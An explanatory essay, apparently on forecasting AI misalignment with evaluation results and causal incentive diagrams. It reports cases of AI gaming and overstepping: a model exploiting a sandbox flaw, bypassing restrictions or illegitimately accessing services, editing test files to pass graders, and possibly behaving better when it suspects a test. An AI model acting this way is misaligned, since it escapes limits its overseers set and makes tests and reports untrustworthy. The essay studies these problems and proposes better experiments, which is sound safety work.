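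The improvement wasn't steady from one release to the next. XenoSpectrum reports that both Anthropic and AISI found Mythos 5, which came after Mythos Preview, to be the most aggressive model they tested. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) described the alignment risk from Mythos 5 as very low. In the system card for the next version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk as low rather than very low, and reported that the model had exploited a flaw in its sandbox and was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

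More capable models can also behave better than less capable ones of the same generation. According to Anthropic, Sonnet 5 was better aligned than its predecessor but less well aligned than the more capable Opus and Mythos models. This contradicts a simple forecast that more capable models will misbehave more, but it doesn't refute a forecast about one flawed reward with everything else fixed, because nobody outside the company knows what else differed between the models.

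### When the model suspects a test

The fall from 39% to about 3% could mean that Anthropic trained the behaviour away, or that newer models are better at recognizing a test. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explains the newer models' better behaviour.

Suspicion of being tested could, arithmetically, account for the whole drop. If Mythos 5.2 used outside material in 39% of the scenarios it believed were real and in none of those it suspected were tests, it would need to suspect a test in 92% of scenarios to score 3.1%. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

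The two figures come from different tests, and a model can mention that it might be in a test without acting differently. So this calculation shows only that the sandbox scores can't rule out suspicion as the explanation for the drop. A better experiment would vary the model's suspicion while keeping the temptation the same. If the rate stayed near 3% when the model believed the task was real, training would be the better explanation.

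Models can also form such suspicions during training. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), citing the Mythos 5 system card, reports that the model showed unspoken awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes in environments prone to grader hacking. In the worked calculation, an agent that could tell two kinds of task apart learned a separate cheating rate for each. An agent that can tell graded work from ungraded work could do the same, and its cheating rate in tests would then be a poor guide to its rate in use.

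Monitoring real use avoids part of this problem. Anthropic found attempts by Opus 5 to get around restrictions, or more rarely to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. These attempts were aimed at finishing the user's task. The rate for Mythos 5 was similar, even though it scored 39% in the sandbox. The two numbers are compatible because most completions don't involve an obstacle the model could bypass. If 1 in 5,000 did, and the model bypassed it 39% of the time, the overall rate would be about 0.008%. To compare models fairly, a developer would have to count how often each one met such an obstacle.

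### A safety judgement that rests on limited ability

Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave the same conclusion as their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. However, they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

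The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

A judgement of this kind can be correct but soon go out of date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 5% chance of attempting something catastrophic, a 2% chance of being able to carry it out, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards. The product is 0.05%. If the chance that it could carry out the attempt rises to 50%, the product becomes 1.25%, which is 25 times higher, even though the model's goals, its incentives and the safeguards have not changed. The case for safety then depends on the other two factors, which Jurkovic and colleagues trusted less.

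Capability was already changing. In another review of the same report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

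Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, and that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, as in the phase transitions that Pan and colleagues reported. Either would undermine a judgement based on limited ability. The judgement would be more useful if it listed the test results that would overturn it.

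A diagram can help identify incentives that a model is still too weak to pursue, because a path in the diagram doesn't disappear when the agent is incompetent. It can't show when the agent will become competent enough to pursue them.

### What a missing path rules out

A missing path supports a much stronger conclusion than a path does, because Everitt and colleagues' proof for missing paths does not assume the agent is optimal. If there is no path through X, replacing X with the value it would take under another decision leaves utility unchanged for every combination of chance events, not just on average. This holds for a random policy, a half-trained network and a perfect optimizer.

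A path in a causal diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. If the diagram is right, it therefore better supports the prediction that an action can't raise the reward, however capable the agent becomes, than the prediction that a capable agent will take that action.

If a diagram has no path from a variable to the agent's objective, changing that variable cannot improve the objective. The agent may still change it as a side effect, as when a coding agent fills up a log folder.

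The recommender example in Everitt and colleagues' 2021 paper shows how such a side effect could do harm. To remove the incentive to manipulate users' opinions, they propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original preferences. Suppose the model predicts a 5% click rate for calm posts and 6% for angry ones, but angry posts make users like the site less, so their actual click rate is only 4%. A recommender rewarded for actual clicks would show calm posts, and one rewarded for predicted clicks would show angry ones. The redesigned system would change users' opinions more than the old one, even though it has no incentive to control them, because it also has no incentive to avoid changing them.

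An agent can also change the variable out of habit, or because it has learned a goal that differs from the reward in the diagram.

It therefore matters which arrow the designers remove. If the tests can't affect the reward, the agent gains nothing by editing them, but it may still do so. Cutting off the agent's access to the tests prevents it from editing them for any reason, even if it has goals nobody intended. Blocking access is the better protection for an off switch, but it works only while the agent can't create a new route. In AISI's test, the simulated network was connected to the internet, which gave the agent a way to create one.

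### Hazard list, test plan or dated prediction

The least demanding way to use a diagram is as a hazard list. Designers mark every variable on a path from the agent's decision to its reward and ask what would happen if the agent controlled each one. For a coding agent, the list might include the test file, the program that runs it, and the record of the result. Many entries will be harmless, but reading the list takes little time, and it is useful even if none of the five premises about future training is true. Its main weakness is that it omits any variable the designers didn't think to include in the diagram.

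A diagram is also useful for designing tests, which can be informative even when its forecast fails. It shows which arrow to cut and what should happen as a result. Farquhar and colleagues ran such a test by removing later rewards from the objective and comparing the agents. For the test file, developers could train one copy of a model with a grader that uses the edited file and another with a grader that restores the original. If both copies edit the file equally often, the incentive in the diagram isn't what causes the edits.

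A causal diagram leaves out much of what is needed to predict when a behaviour will appear. In the worked calculation, the coding agent's cheating rate could reach 50% at step 69, at step 5 million or never, depending on the starting rate and the learning rule, even though the diagram had the same three arrows in each case. *SimHack* forecast the onset of hacking, but it used recorded training runs and no causal diagram.

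A forecaster could still make a claim worth checking by adding the missing quantities. The claim might be, "After 2,000 training steps, this model will edit the test file in at least half of its attempts at problems it solves less than 20% of the time. If the grader restores the original file, the model will edit it in less than 1% of those attempts." The number of steps and both editing rates have to come from measurements of the model and its training. The diagram gives a reason to expect the rates to differ between the two graders.
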